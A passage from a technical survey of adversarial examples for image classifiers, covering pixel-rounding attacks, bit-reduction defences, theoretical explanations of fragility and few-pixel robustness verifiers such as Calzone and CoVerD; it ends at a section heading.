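Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) built rounding into a gradient attack. In *Walking on the Edge*, they argue that an adversarial image has to be a proper image, because an attacker will want to publish it. Their attack first crosses the classifier's decision boundary, then moves along it to look for a smaller change. During this search it rounds the pixel values, rescaling each step beforehand so that the rounded change has the intended length. They report finding smaller changes in 20 steps than the best earlier attack found in 100.

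In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repair the image at the end by rounding each value in the direction the gradient favours, as in the last row of the table. If that fails, their method changes a selected share of the channel values by one level, choosing those with the largest estimated influence on the network's answer. They tested it with 14 attacks on ten networks and report that it preserved more successful attacks than rounding up, rounding to the nearest whole number or dropping the fraction.

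TIFF and OpenEXR files avoid the problem because they can store fractions, as Zhu and colleagues note, but most image collections for machine learning use JPEG, PNG or BMP, which store whole numbers.

### Defences that discard the low bits

One defence against harmful changes in the low bits is to delete those bits before the network receives the image. Deleting only the last bit protects completely against changes that flip only that bit. Such a flip turns 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, and deleting the last bit makes the two values in each pair identical.

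It doesn't protect against one-level changes, because these can also cross from one pair to the next. The clearest case is a defence that keeps only the top bit:

- 100 is 01100100, so the defence keeps a 0. Moving it to 101 makes no difference.
- 127 is 01111111, so the defence keeps a 0.
- 128 is 10000000, so the defence keeps a 1.

If a defence reduces each pixel to two values, displayed as black and white, a change of one level from 127 to 128 makes the network receive white instead of black. The defence erases most small changes but greatly magnifies the few that cross the boundary between the two values.

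These effects can cancel out. Suppose the defence keeps the top three bits, which sorts the channel values into bins 32 levels wide. An attacker who may move each value by one level can push it into the next bin only if it is already at the edge of its bin on the side that helps the attack. That applies to about 1 value in 32, but each value that crosses then moves by 32 levels. If the picture's values are evenly spread and the margin responds in proportion to each change, the defence doesn't weaken the attack overall.

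This is only a rough guide, because real networks don't respond in exact proportion to changes of 32 levels. But it suggests the defence should work when few pixels lie near an edge and fail when many do. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) reported roughly this pattern in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*.

On MNIST, reducing each pixel to black or white kept accuracy high and made networks much harder to attack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, enough to raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7. The defence rounds at a threshold of 0.5, so it restores both to their original values. Only the grey pixels around the pen strokes can be pushed across that threshold.

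The results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The defence did not substantially improve robustness on CIFAR-10, photographs of German traffic signs or ImageNet. Discarding bits helped an ordinary ImageNet network little even when Chen and colleagues limited the attacker to a single gradient step and a change of one level per channel value, the smallest that can be stored.

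#### How an attacker gets past the rounding

Discarding bits can look like an effective defense in a careless test because it hides the gradient. A small change that keeps each pixel value in the same bin doesn't change the network's input, so the gradient is zero and gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction in which to change the image.

Chen and colleagues used a known way round this, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The program runs the real defence when it checks the network's answer, but uses a smooth imitation of the defence when it computes the gradient. The imitation replaces each value with a weighted average of the allowed colours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Its output changes a little whenever the image does, so the program can use the gradient to choose which way to change the image.

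Earlier defences failed for the same reason. According to Addepalli and colleagues, Guo and colleagues proposed reducing the number of bits, along with other ways of processing the image, and Athalye and colleagues then broke the defence. Xu and colleagues had instead used bit reduction to detect altered images. They compared the network's scores for an image before and after the reduction and rejected the image if the scores differed too much. But He and colleagues got past this check by constructing changes that still fooled the network after the reduction.

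#### Choosing better bins

Evenly spaced bins may be a poor choice for some sets of images. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

They therefore chose the allowed colours from those common in the pictures themselves, but the defence still failed on CIFAR-10. To keep accuracy high, the defence has to replace each pixel with a similar colour, which requires many colours close together. To resist attacks, it also needs wide gaps between the groups of pixels that share a colour, so that a small change can't move a pixel from one group to another. MNIST pixels form two such groups, but the colours in CIFAR-10 have no clear gaps between them.

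Chen and colleagues conclude that discarding pixel detail is unlikely to protect a fragile network except on very simple images. They expect the same difficulty for defences that simplify small patches instead of single pixels.

### Training a network to rely on the high bits

Addepalli and colleagues took a different approach. Their network receives the full image when it is in use, but during training it also receives a coarse copy with the low bits removed. The training penalises it for giving the two versions different scores:

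loss = usual penalty for wrong answers + λ × squared distance between the two sets of scores

The number λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy. The network is meant to base its answer mainly on the high bits and use the low bits only to refine it. This method has no rounding step for an attacker to bypass.

For CIFAR-10, the coarse copy keeps three of the eight bits. The program first adds a random number between −8 and 8 to each channel value. It then sets the last five bits to zero and adds 16, which puts the result in the middle of its bin.

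The random number makes the jump between neighbouring values less abrupt. Without it, 127 would always become 112 and 128 would always become 144, a gap of 32 levels. With it, 127 becomes 112 about 56% of the time and 144 otherwise, while 128 becomes each half the time. The network therefore receives almost the same mixture for both.

The tests allowed each channel value to change by up to eight levels, so they were much harsher than a lowest-bit test. The attack took 1,000 gradient steps.

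| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean pictures | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Bit-plane consistency | 82.4% | 34.4% |
| The same without the random number | 82.6% | 30.1% |
| Random noise instead of removing bits | 82.6% | 31.9% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 47.0% |

Bit-plane training was much better than ordinary training but clearly weaker than adversarial training, and it reduced accuracy on clean pictures by about as much as adversarial training did. Its advantage over adversarial training is speed, since one pass through the training data took 69 seconds instead of 258. Ordinary training took 40.

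In the fourth row, Addepalli and colleagues kept the penalty for disagreement but compared each picture with a noisy copy instead of a coarse one. This gave 31.9%, only 2.5 points less than the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from penalising the network when small changes alter its scores, and using the bits to make those changes seems to matter less.

Noise without that penalty may do little to prevent errors on attacked images. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to MNIST training pictures, with changes of up to 0.25, their network still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% without noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. The two experiments used different images and networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

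Many defences of this type had failed because they hid the gradient, so Addepalli and colleagues checked for this problem. Restarting the attack from 1,000 random starting points lowered accuracy only from 35.6% to 34.9% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. They also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, including one that tried to keep the low bits of the altered picture small, but these made no real difference.

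A variant of their method, which measured the distance between the scores by adding up absolute instead of squared differences, failed the same kind of check. At first it looked better than the original, with 92.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 35.9% after the attack. But with 100 restarts on a sample of 1,000 pictures, its accuracy under attack fell from 37.5% to 24.8%, which showed that it was the weaker network.

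The method also worked on ImageNet, with a similar gap. The bit-plane network classified 32.9% of photographs correctly against an attack that aimed at a particular wrong label, compared with 43.4% for an adversarially trained network. Both figures would probably have been lower if the attacker had accepted any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the bit-plane network's accuracy was 63.1% when the attack aimed at a random wrong label, but 34.4% when any wrong label counted as a success.

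## What mathematics explains about small changes

Experiments show that one-level changes can make a network misclassify an image, but not why such small changes matter. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the simplest explanation. Each change has a tiny effect on the network's output, but a photograph has over a hundred thousand channel values, and an attacker can choose the changes so that all their effects add up.

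### Adding up many small effects

Suppose a classifier's margin is a weighted sum of the channel values. Each value *x* has a weight *w*, which says how fast the margin rises as that value rises:

margin = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + constant

An attacker who may move each value by at most ε lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. Every move then reduces the margin, and the total is:

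largest fall in the margin = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the average effect is zero, because helpful and harmful moves are equally likely. They rarely cancel exactly, and the typical leftover is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights:

typical random shift = ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Goodfellow and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why training on random noise gives little protection against deliberate attacks. In many cases the noise has almost no effect on the score, so the network learns nothing from it.

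Suppose all 150,528 weights for a 224 by 224 colour photograph have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing every value by one level, each in the direction that lowers the margin, reduces the margin by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or 5.9. Changing every value by one level in random directions typically shifts it by 0.015. If the margin is 0.9, the chosen change overturns the decision, while a random change would have to shift the margin by about 59 times the typical amount.

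The ratio between the two shifts is √150,528, or 388. Random moves would need steps of 388 levels to match chosen moves of one level, but a channel value can move by at most 255. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the ratio is 55. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. For the photograph, the ratio would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve around zero, and 1 if a single value carried all the weight.

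### What a few pixels can do in the same model

Turning a pixel from black to white moves its three channel values by the whole range. With weights of 0.01, that changes the margin by at most 0.03, so it takes about 197 such pixels to match the effect of changing every channel in the image by one level. This assumes that each channel in those pixels can move the whole range in the direction the attacker needs. A mid-grey pixel can move only half as far, so the attacker would need twice as many.

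Flipping only the lowest bits reduces the margin about half as much as one-level changes do, because only about half of the values can flip in the direction that helps the attacker. The flips reduce the margin by about 2.95, which is equivalent to fully changing 98 pixels.

Changing 20 pixels should therefore have only a tenth of the effect of changing every pixel by one level. Yet it made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify most of the photographs it had classified correctly. Either the model's margins on those photographs were so small that changing every pixel by a tenth of a level would also have changed its decisions, or the search found pixels with far more influence than average.

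The CIFAR-10 results suggest that some pixels are unusually influential. The images are so small that changing every pixel by one level produces the same total change as changing just four pixels across their full range. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of 2.3 levels on average to reach the easiest wrong label, which is equivalent to about nine full pixels. But changing five pixels was enough to make the ordinary ResNet-18 misclassify nearly all the images. This comparison is rough because the two networks had different designs.

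A linear model can have influential pixels if its weights are uneven. An attacker who can change only a few pixels benefits when the weight is concentrated in a few places, while one who can change every pixel by one level benefits when it is spread out. In real networks, though, the gradient poorly predicts what happens when a pixel is replaced outright. Much of the influence of the most damaging pixels must come from the network's nonlinearity, which a linear model leaves out. The linear argument therefore explains failures from one-level changes much better than failures from few-pixel changes.

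### Objections to the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks behave in nearly linear ways, though they aren't linear, because this makes training easier. They also showed that a truly linear classifier can fail badly. Logistic regression, which bases its answer on one weighted sum, misclassified 1.6% of MNIST 3s and 7s, but 99% when every pixel moved by 64 levels in the harmful direction.

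Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, but dispute it in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, credit Tanay and Griffin with showing that sums over many inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial images.

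They aren't sufficient because the margin matters too. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that an image is easy to push across a linear boundary when its margin is small compared with the length of the weight vector. In the example above, the weight vector has a length of 3.88 and the margin is 0.9, so the boundary is only 0.23 away in Euclidean distance. If the margin were 20, the same weights would put the boundary 5.2 away, and changing every value by one level would no longer reach it. A larger picture gives an attacker more values to change, but it can also contain more evidence for the right answer, in which case the margin grows too.

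*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples, although its controlled experiments gave the linear account some support.

A second objection concerns the networks themselves. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of image space, and its slopes change at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version and found that the two lie in different regions. The line also crossed more borders than lines in random directions, so the attack direction was unusually non-linear. The paper says this falsifies the linear account's basic assumption. That seems a little strong to me, because the account's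 prediction can still hold across many borders if the slopes barely change at each one. But the result does rule out the simplest version of the account, in which the original and altered images share one linear region.

Measurements of the decision boundary are harder to reconcile with a linear model. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on for 50 directions. The size of the change needed grew only slowly from the first direction to the last.

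A linear ten-class classifier couldn't behave like this. Nine flat boundaries separate the correct class from the others, so after at most nine such directions, every remaining direction runs parallel to all the boundaries and never crosses one (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The boundary also stayed close in directions between the 50 directions, which is evidence against an early idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets.

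Paiton and colleagues also compared ordinary with adversarially trained networks, and found that adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. If networks failed because they were too linear, we might expect the robust ones to have more strongly curved boundaries. This test is indirect, because Goodfellow and colleagues were writing about how the scores respond to the image, and a flat boundary doesn't guarantee linear scores. These objections undermine the claim that linearity is the main cause of the weakness, but they don't affect the arithmetic of many small effects, which needs only slopes that stay roughly constant over a very short step.

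### Dai and Gifford's theorem

Dai and Gifford's theorem applies to any rule that assigns a label to each possible image, however the rule works. They prove it by counting images.

Images of a given size form a network called a Hamming graph, in which each image is a point and a line joins two images if they differ in exactly one channel value. The number of steps between two images is therefore the number of channel values that differ. A class is a set of points, and an image withstands *d* changes if every point within *d* steps of it belongs to the same class.

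A small example shows why few images can withstand many changes. There are 512 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose one class contains the 256 images with at most four white pixels. An image is sure to stay in this class after any one pixel changes only if it has at most three white pixels, which 130 images do. To withstand any two changes, it must have at most two white pixels, which only 46 images (18% of the class) do. Most of the class is near its boundary because there are far more ways to choose three or four white pixels than none or one.

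The crowding is more extreme in larger images. A theorem about Hamming graphs gives the minimum amount a set grows when we add every point within a given number of steps. Dai and Gifford apply it to the robust part of a class, the images that stay in the class after any *d* or fewer changes. If we add every image within *d* steps of the robust part, the enlarged set still lies inside the class. When the class holds at most half of all images, the enlarged set does too, so the robust part must be small.

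For images with sides of *n* pixels and *h* channels, and any positive number *c*, the result is:

share of the class that withstands 2 + c√h × n changed values < 2e^(−2c²)

Setting 2e^(−2c²) to 0.01 shows that the share drops below 1% at a *c* of about 1.63. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √h × n is 388, so the bound is 2 + 1.63 × 388, or about 634. Fewer than 1% of the images in any such class therefore keep their classification under every change to 634 channel values, which is 0.4% of the values in the image. The 388 is the same √150,528 as in the linear argument, and it appears for a similar reason, because the total of many independent values usually stays within a few multiples of that square root from its average.

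The limit is about 367 whole pixels, or 0.7% of the image. For CIFAR-10 it is 54 pixels, about 5%. The limit grows with the image's side length, while the total number of pixels grows with the square of that length, so the share of pixels needed shrinks as images get larger.

#### The bit-depth result

Dai and Gifford have a separate bound for the Euclidean length of a change, which depends on *b*, the number of bits per channel value:

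share of the class that withstands a length of c + 2n√h/2ᵇ < 2e^(−c²/2)

The second part of the length comes from rounding. The proof moves from the stored image to a nearby one with unrounded values, then a fixed distance to reach another class, and then back to an image that a file can store. More bits make the first and last steps shorter.

With 8 bits and a share of 1%, *c* is 3.26 and the rounding part is 3.03, for a total of about 6.3. With 16 bits, the total falls to about 3.3 and no longer depends much on the size of the image.

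A change of one level in every channel value has a length of only 1.52. The rounding part alone is twice that, so at 8 bits the theorem has no consequences for one-level changes, whatever share we choose. Every value would have to change by about four levels for the length to reach 6.3.

#### Why it does not settle the matter for photographs

The theorem gives every possible image equal weight. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values with 256 possible settings each, and almost all of the combinations look like coloured static. Photographs are such a small share of possible images that the theorem would hold whether all or none of them were among the 1% that withstand 634 changes.

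Dai and Gifford use an example classifier to show that their bound can't be improved by much. It adds up all the channel values and labels the image 0 if the total is below half the maximum, and 1 otherwise. For our image size, at least 60% of the images it labels 0 keep that label no matter which 36 values are changed. So no proof that covers every classifier could show that changing 36 values is enough to change the label of most images.

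But if a photograph's average brightness is 45% of the maximum, its total is about 7,500 below the threshold. Changing one value can raise the total by at most 1, so an attacker must alter at least about 7,500 values, over ten times the theorem's 634. This classifier is useless for recognising anything, but it would be extremely robust on most photographs, even though nearly all the images in its class are fragile.

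The theorem therefore doesn't predict that ordinary networks will fail on photographs when 50 pixels change. It also gives no grounds for excusing those failures as unavoidable, since 50 is well below 367.

The result also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who looks at images on a monitor and either labels each one or leaves it unlabelled, while a program repeats the earlier answer for any image that comes up again. If the person leaves most static unlabelled, the labelled images together make up less than half of all images. Small changes can then turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones.

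Dai and Gifford illustrate what a typical labelled image would be by overlaying a sketch of a parachute on static. The result clearly shows a parachute, although the sketch changes few values, and erasing a few lines would remove the meaning again. They conclude that a system matching human vision shouldn't resist all small changes, because people don't. The bounds are the same for people and networks, so they can't explain why the two respond differently to the same altered photograph.

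### Changing about as many values as there are classes

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Shamir, Safran and colleagues had already objected to earlier proofs of this general kind. They argued that natural images might lie deep inside their class, far from any boundary, in which case the proofs would not apply to them. The proofs also covered only untargeted attacks. Shamir and colleagues wanted to explain why attackers can start from a particular image and reach any class they choose by changing only a few inputs.

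The explanation begins with flat boundaries. Twenty of them can divide image space into about a million cells, each defined by which side of every boundary it lies on. Raising one input value moves the image towards one side or the other of each boundary, which gives a pattern of 20 signs. If that pattern matches the target cell's, the attacker can keep raising the same value until the image reaches the cell.

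With 2²⁰ possible patterns, finding a match for a single value takes roughly a million inputs. But combining two values in different proportions can produce 40 patterns, and 250 inputs form 31,125 pairs. In experiments with random boundaries, the pairs from 250 inputs reached about 35% of the patterns, and the share rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

For a network with *m* classes, they describe a procedure that changes about *m* values:

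1. Pick any image that the network already puts in the wanted class. Blend the original gradually into it and record the network's *m* scores along the way.
2. Go back to the original and allow only *m* of its values to change.
3. Within one linear region, *m* values control *m* scores through a set of *m* equations. Solve them to find the changes that move the scores along the recorded path.
4. At the border of a region, write down the new equations and continue until the scores match those of the other image.

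Moving the same value a thousand times still counts as changing one value, so the ℓ0 size never exceeds *m*. The argument doesn't work for Euclidean length, because repeated moves add up.

The procedure can get stuck at a border if the equations on the far side send it back. Allowing one extra value to change lets it get around this, which is why the paper's figure is *m* + 1. The procedure might also take ever smaller steps without reaching its target, and the paper doesn't prove that this never happens.

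The researchers tested the idea on a small MNIST network with 95.7% accuracy. For ten classes, the predicted number of pixel changes needed is 11. By changing the same 11 pixels of a 7 in different ways, they made the network give it the same scores as an image of each other digit. They found no such examples when changing only 10 pixels.

Shamir and colleagues let input values range from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is the main weakness of their analysis for our purposes. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to images. In the earlier linear example, one value with a weight of 0.01 would have to move by 90 times its full range to overcome a margin of 0.9. If every value stays within its legal range, the attacker has to change at least 90 values, or 30 pixels. Shamir and colleagues leave open the trade-off between the number of values and their range.

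The range of allowed colours also matters in practice. The analysis suggests that adversarial training should not affect whether such changes exist, but when pixels were limited to legal colours, networks trained on sparse attacks withstood 20-pixel searches on far more pictures than ordinary networks did. The count of *m* + 1 also applies to copying a full set of scores. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can often succeed with fewer changes, which is why 20 pixels, or 60 channel values, can be enough for a network with 1,000 classes.

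### The dimpled manifold

Two years later, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed a geometric account of changes that are small in Euclidean length. It assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin sheet in image space. There are relatively few independent ways to move along the sheet, such as turning an object or changing the light, and vastly more ways to move off it, most of which add something like static.

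Training uses only images from the sheet. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary between cats and dogs first settles very close to the sheet and almost parallel to it, rather than cutting across it far from most pictures. They call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, training bends the boundary slightly below the sheet at images of one class and slightly above it at images of the other.

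An attacker can then cross the boundary by taking a tiny step off the sheet. Shallow dimples are enough for correct answers because the network's confidence changes very steeply away from the sheet. This steepness makes training easier, but it also means that a small change is enough for an attack. Because the step is nearly at right angles to the direction of real dog pictures, the perturbation looks like noise.

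They could plot the boundary in two and three dimensions and watch both phases happen. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports a similar dimpled boundary in a two-class toy problem. Ordinary training gave perfect test accuracy but 0% under attack. A different training method kept the boundary further from the data and scored 75.5% under the same attack. So the close boundary resulted from how the network learned, and the task didn't require it.

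For real pictures, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Attacks that had to leave this approximate sheet needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while attacks that had to stay on it needed much larger ones. The changes that stayed on the sheet made visual sense. For example, the attack turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a circle at the top.

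In *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. They trained a new network only on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, such as cats altered so that a classifier took them for dogs and then labelled "dog". The new network still recognised many ordinary cats and dogs correctly, and they infer that it had learned from the brittle patterns.

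On the dimpled account, the first attack moved each cat a little below the sheet and each dog a little above. The new network's boundary followed this shifted sheet and then bent back to fit the labels, so it ended up close to the first network's boundary. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed other adversarial examples that are quirks of a classifier and reflect nothing in the data, so brittle patterns can't account for every case.

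The dimpled account also has gaps. The analysis covers only two classes and measures changes only by Euclidean length, and the autoencoder's sheet is an approximation. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell during the first rounds of training, but it was already small before training began, so clinging can't fully explain why the distance is small. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why changes that fool one network often fool another.

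*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that researchers have also found adversarial examples on the sheet of natural images. Those researchers treat them as ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar pictures.

The curvature measurements may be a bigger problem for the dimpled account. Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which forces the boundary to make sharper turns, but Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. That contradicts the simple version of the account, though deep, wide dimples might still be quite flat near any one image. Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature around only 50 images and don't present their result as a test of the account.

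In this account, a bright dot and faint static both move a picture off the sheet, but the account gives no testable number for how many pixels must change before the picture crosses the boundary.

### How much of image space a class takes up

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look at the set of all images that a network puts in a given class with more than 90% confidence. If this set spreads through nearly all of image space, every image should be close to it.

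To sample the set, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528, compared with about 20. Most of the samples looked like static to people.

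Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions. The most robust network's sets had about 250, and its samples for a few classes started to look like real animals.

The method itself may produce some of the correlation. The samples start as random static, which already varies in almost every direction. If small changes to the static are enough to make a network confident, the finished samples keep that variation and their measured dimension is high. Fragility may therefore be partly causing the high dimension, whereas the theory holds that high dimension causes fragility.

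The distances they calculate are also much larger than the changes real attacks make. They model the set as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and work out how far a random image is from it. The squared distance drops from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. Changing every channel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level moves it a distance of 0.22, and changing them all by eight levels moves it 1.7.

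## Proving that no few-pixel change alters a decision

A failed attack may have missed a harmful change, so only a certificate can show that a decision is safe. Testing every possible change would provide one, but this is impractical. A 28 by 28 MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each set allows 1.1 trillion combinations of grey levels. A computer that tested a billion images a second would need about 85 million years to test them all.

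Exact verifiers prove that a decision stays the same across huge groups of altered images at once, so they don't have to check each image separately. Randomized ablation instead replaces the classifier with a vote whose result a few pixels can't change.

### Bounding the margin

A verifier can let a pixel take any value in its range and work out how low the margin could go. If the margin stays above zero, the right class wins for every colour that pixel could have. Finding the exact minimum is slow, so most verifiers calculate a number that is guaranteed to be no higher. The usual method is linear relaxation:

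1. The verifier works out the range of inputs that each ReLU unit in the first layer could receive.
2. It replaces each unit with two straight lines, one never above the unit's true output and one never below it.
3. It repeats this layer by layer, until it has a weighted sum of the pixel values that is never higher than the margin.
4. It finds the lowest value of that sum over all allowed images. A positive result against every rival class is a proof.

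The straight lines introduce some slack. Suppose a unit's input lies between −1 and 3. The upper line runs from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 3 at 3, so for an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.75, when the true output is 0. If the input could only range from 0.1 to 3, the unit would output it unchanged and there would be no slack. A negative result in step 4 may therefore come from a harmful change or from slack alone, and the verifier can't determine which.

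### Adding up the largest contributions

Step 4 is easy when the attacker may change at most *k* pixels. For each pixel, the verifier calculates the most that changing it could lower the weighted sum, adding up the three channels for a colour image. This is the pixel's contribution. The bound is then:

margin ≥ weighted sum for the original image − total of the *k* largest contributions

Gradient-guided Random Search scores pixels with much the same arithmetic as a relaxation-based proof, but it takes its slopes from the gradient. Its scores therefore only predict the effect of changing a pixel, whereas slopes from a relaxation give a guaranteed bound on that effect.

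*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example of a small network with three inputs, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 7*c*, which is 3.95 for the original inputs of −0.3, 0 and 0.65. Changing *a*, *b* and *c* can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The unit's output could therefore fall to −12 if all three inputs may change, but only to −10.6 if at most two may change. The network's final output has a lower bound of −1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so only the second bound proves that the final output stays positive.

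For real networks, this bound is usually too loose to use alone. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on one-pixel changes, using 100 pictures for each of eight networks. An exact tool had shown how many pictures were robust for each network. The bound proved 94 of the 97 robust cases for a fully connected MNIST network, but only 0 to 57 of the 93 to 95 robust cases for each of four convolutional MNIST networks. It proved none for the two Fashion-MNIST networks or the CIFAR-10 network, although each was robust on at least 61 pictures.

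Part of the problem is that the verifier has to cover a change to any pixel. It gives each unit the range that the worst pixel for that unit would produce, so many units have wide ranges at once, even if no single pixel could affect all of them so strongly. Allowing changes in only part of the picture narrows the ranges and reduces the slack.

### Covering designs

If no change to a particular set of 34 pixels alters a classifier's decision, then no change to any four of those pixels does either, so one check is enough for all 46,376 sets of four. To cover the whole image, a verifier needs a collection of large sets, called blocks, such that every set of *k* pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.

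Take a picture with four pixels, A, B, C and D, and an attacker who may change two. There are six pairs of pixels, but three blocks are enough:

| Block | Pairs inside it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | AB, AC, BC |
| A, B, D | AB, AD, BD |
| B, C, D | BC, BD, CD |

If the verifier proves all three blocks safe, no change to two pixels can alter the decision. Two blocks of three pixels wouldn't be enough. For example, ABC and ABD leave out the pair CD.

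A block can also fail even when every pair in it is safe, because the check lets all three pixels change at once. If block ABC fails, the verifier checks the pairs AB, AC and BC separately.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built this idea into a tool called Calzone in 2023. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first few-pixel robustness verifier whose guarantee does not rely on random sampling. Calzone starts with large blocks and splits any that fail into smaller ones. If a block of *k* pixels fails, Calzone uses a slower exact solver, which treats each ReLU unit as an on/off choice. The solver either proves the block safe or finds an altered image that fools the network, so Calzone always reaches an answer given enough time.

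The best block size depends on the network and the picture. Larger blocks require fewer checks, but those checks fail more often. Calzone tests 400 random sets of each size up to 99 pixels, then uses the success rates and running times to plan the search.

### Better coverings in CoVerD

Calzone often failed to finish five-pixel problems within five hours, partly because its coverings were inefficient. On average, they had 4.0 times as many blocks as the best general lower bound for four-pixel changes and 8.4 times as many for five-pixel changes.

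Shapira and colleagues' CoVerD gets smaller coverings from projective geometry. The simplest example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each, arranged so that every pair of points lies on exactly one line:

123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345, 367

These geometric designs exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the number of pixels in an image. CoVerD therefore takes a design with too many points and deletes the extra ones. If we delete 5, 6 and 7 from the Fano plane, the lines become 123, 14, 1, 24, 2, 34 and 3. The lines with a single point contain no pairs, so a verifier can ignore them, and the other four lines cover every pair of the remaining points.

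This is one block more than in the table above, so the method doesn't help with four pixels. But it helps with MNIST digits, where the new coverings averaged 8% fewer blocks than the lower bound for four-pixel changes and 15% fewer for five. This is possible because the bound applies only to coverings whose blocks are all the same size.

The average block size follows from simple counting:

average block size = pixels in the image × (original block size / original number of points)

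For four-pixel changes to an MNIST digit, one design has 292,561 points and 292,561 blocks of 12,720 points each. Keeping only 784 points, one for each pixel, leaves an average of 784 × 12,720 / 292,561, or about 34 pixels per block. Because this calculation uses only the number of points and the block size, CoVerD can compare designs without building them.

In one run on a fully connected network, the verifier succeeded on 94% of sampled blocks of 34 pixels but only 66% of those with 41. CoVerD predicted that a design with the smaller blocks would take 21 minutes. A design with about 41 pixels per block had fewer than half as many blocks, but its predicted time was 28 minutes because more blocks would fail. CoVerD used the smaller blocks and proved the picture safe in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. The proof took 659,326 checks, though the picture has 15.6 billion sets of four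 pixels, and CoVerD never needed the exact solver.

CoVerD verified robust pictures on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

### The convex-hull bound

Calzone and the original CoVerD let every pixel in a block change at once, which is much more than the attacker can do. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed much of this excess by summing only the *k* largest contributions within each block, where *k* is the number of pixels the attacker may change. If a block has 34 pixels and the attacker may change four, the bound counts four contributions instead of 34.

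They also worked out why this sum fits linear relaxation so well. The set of few-pixel changes is non-convex, and its convex hull consists of those changes and all their averages. For a greyscale image, the hull includes any change that moves each pixel some fraction of the way to an end of its range, as long as the fractions add up to no more than *k*. If *k* is ten, for example, twenty pixels could each move halfway.

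A weighted sum always reaches its lowest value at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a real change to at most *k* pixels, so allowing the averages doesn't loosen the bound.

A simpler shape keeps the limit on the fractions but lets pixels go beyond their legal range. In images with many pixels, its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but its bound is much worse because one pixel could use up the whole limit. The verifier would therefore have to subtract *k* times the largest contribution, which gives −19.15 instead of −10.6 in the example with three inputs.

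The hull bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest robust cases, with a typical speed-up of about three.

### How FocusBranch divides the problem

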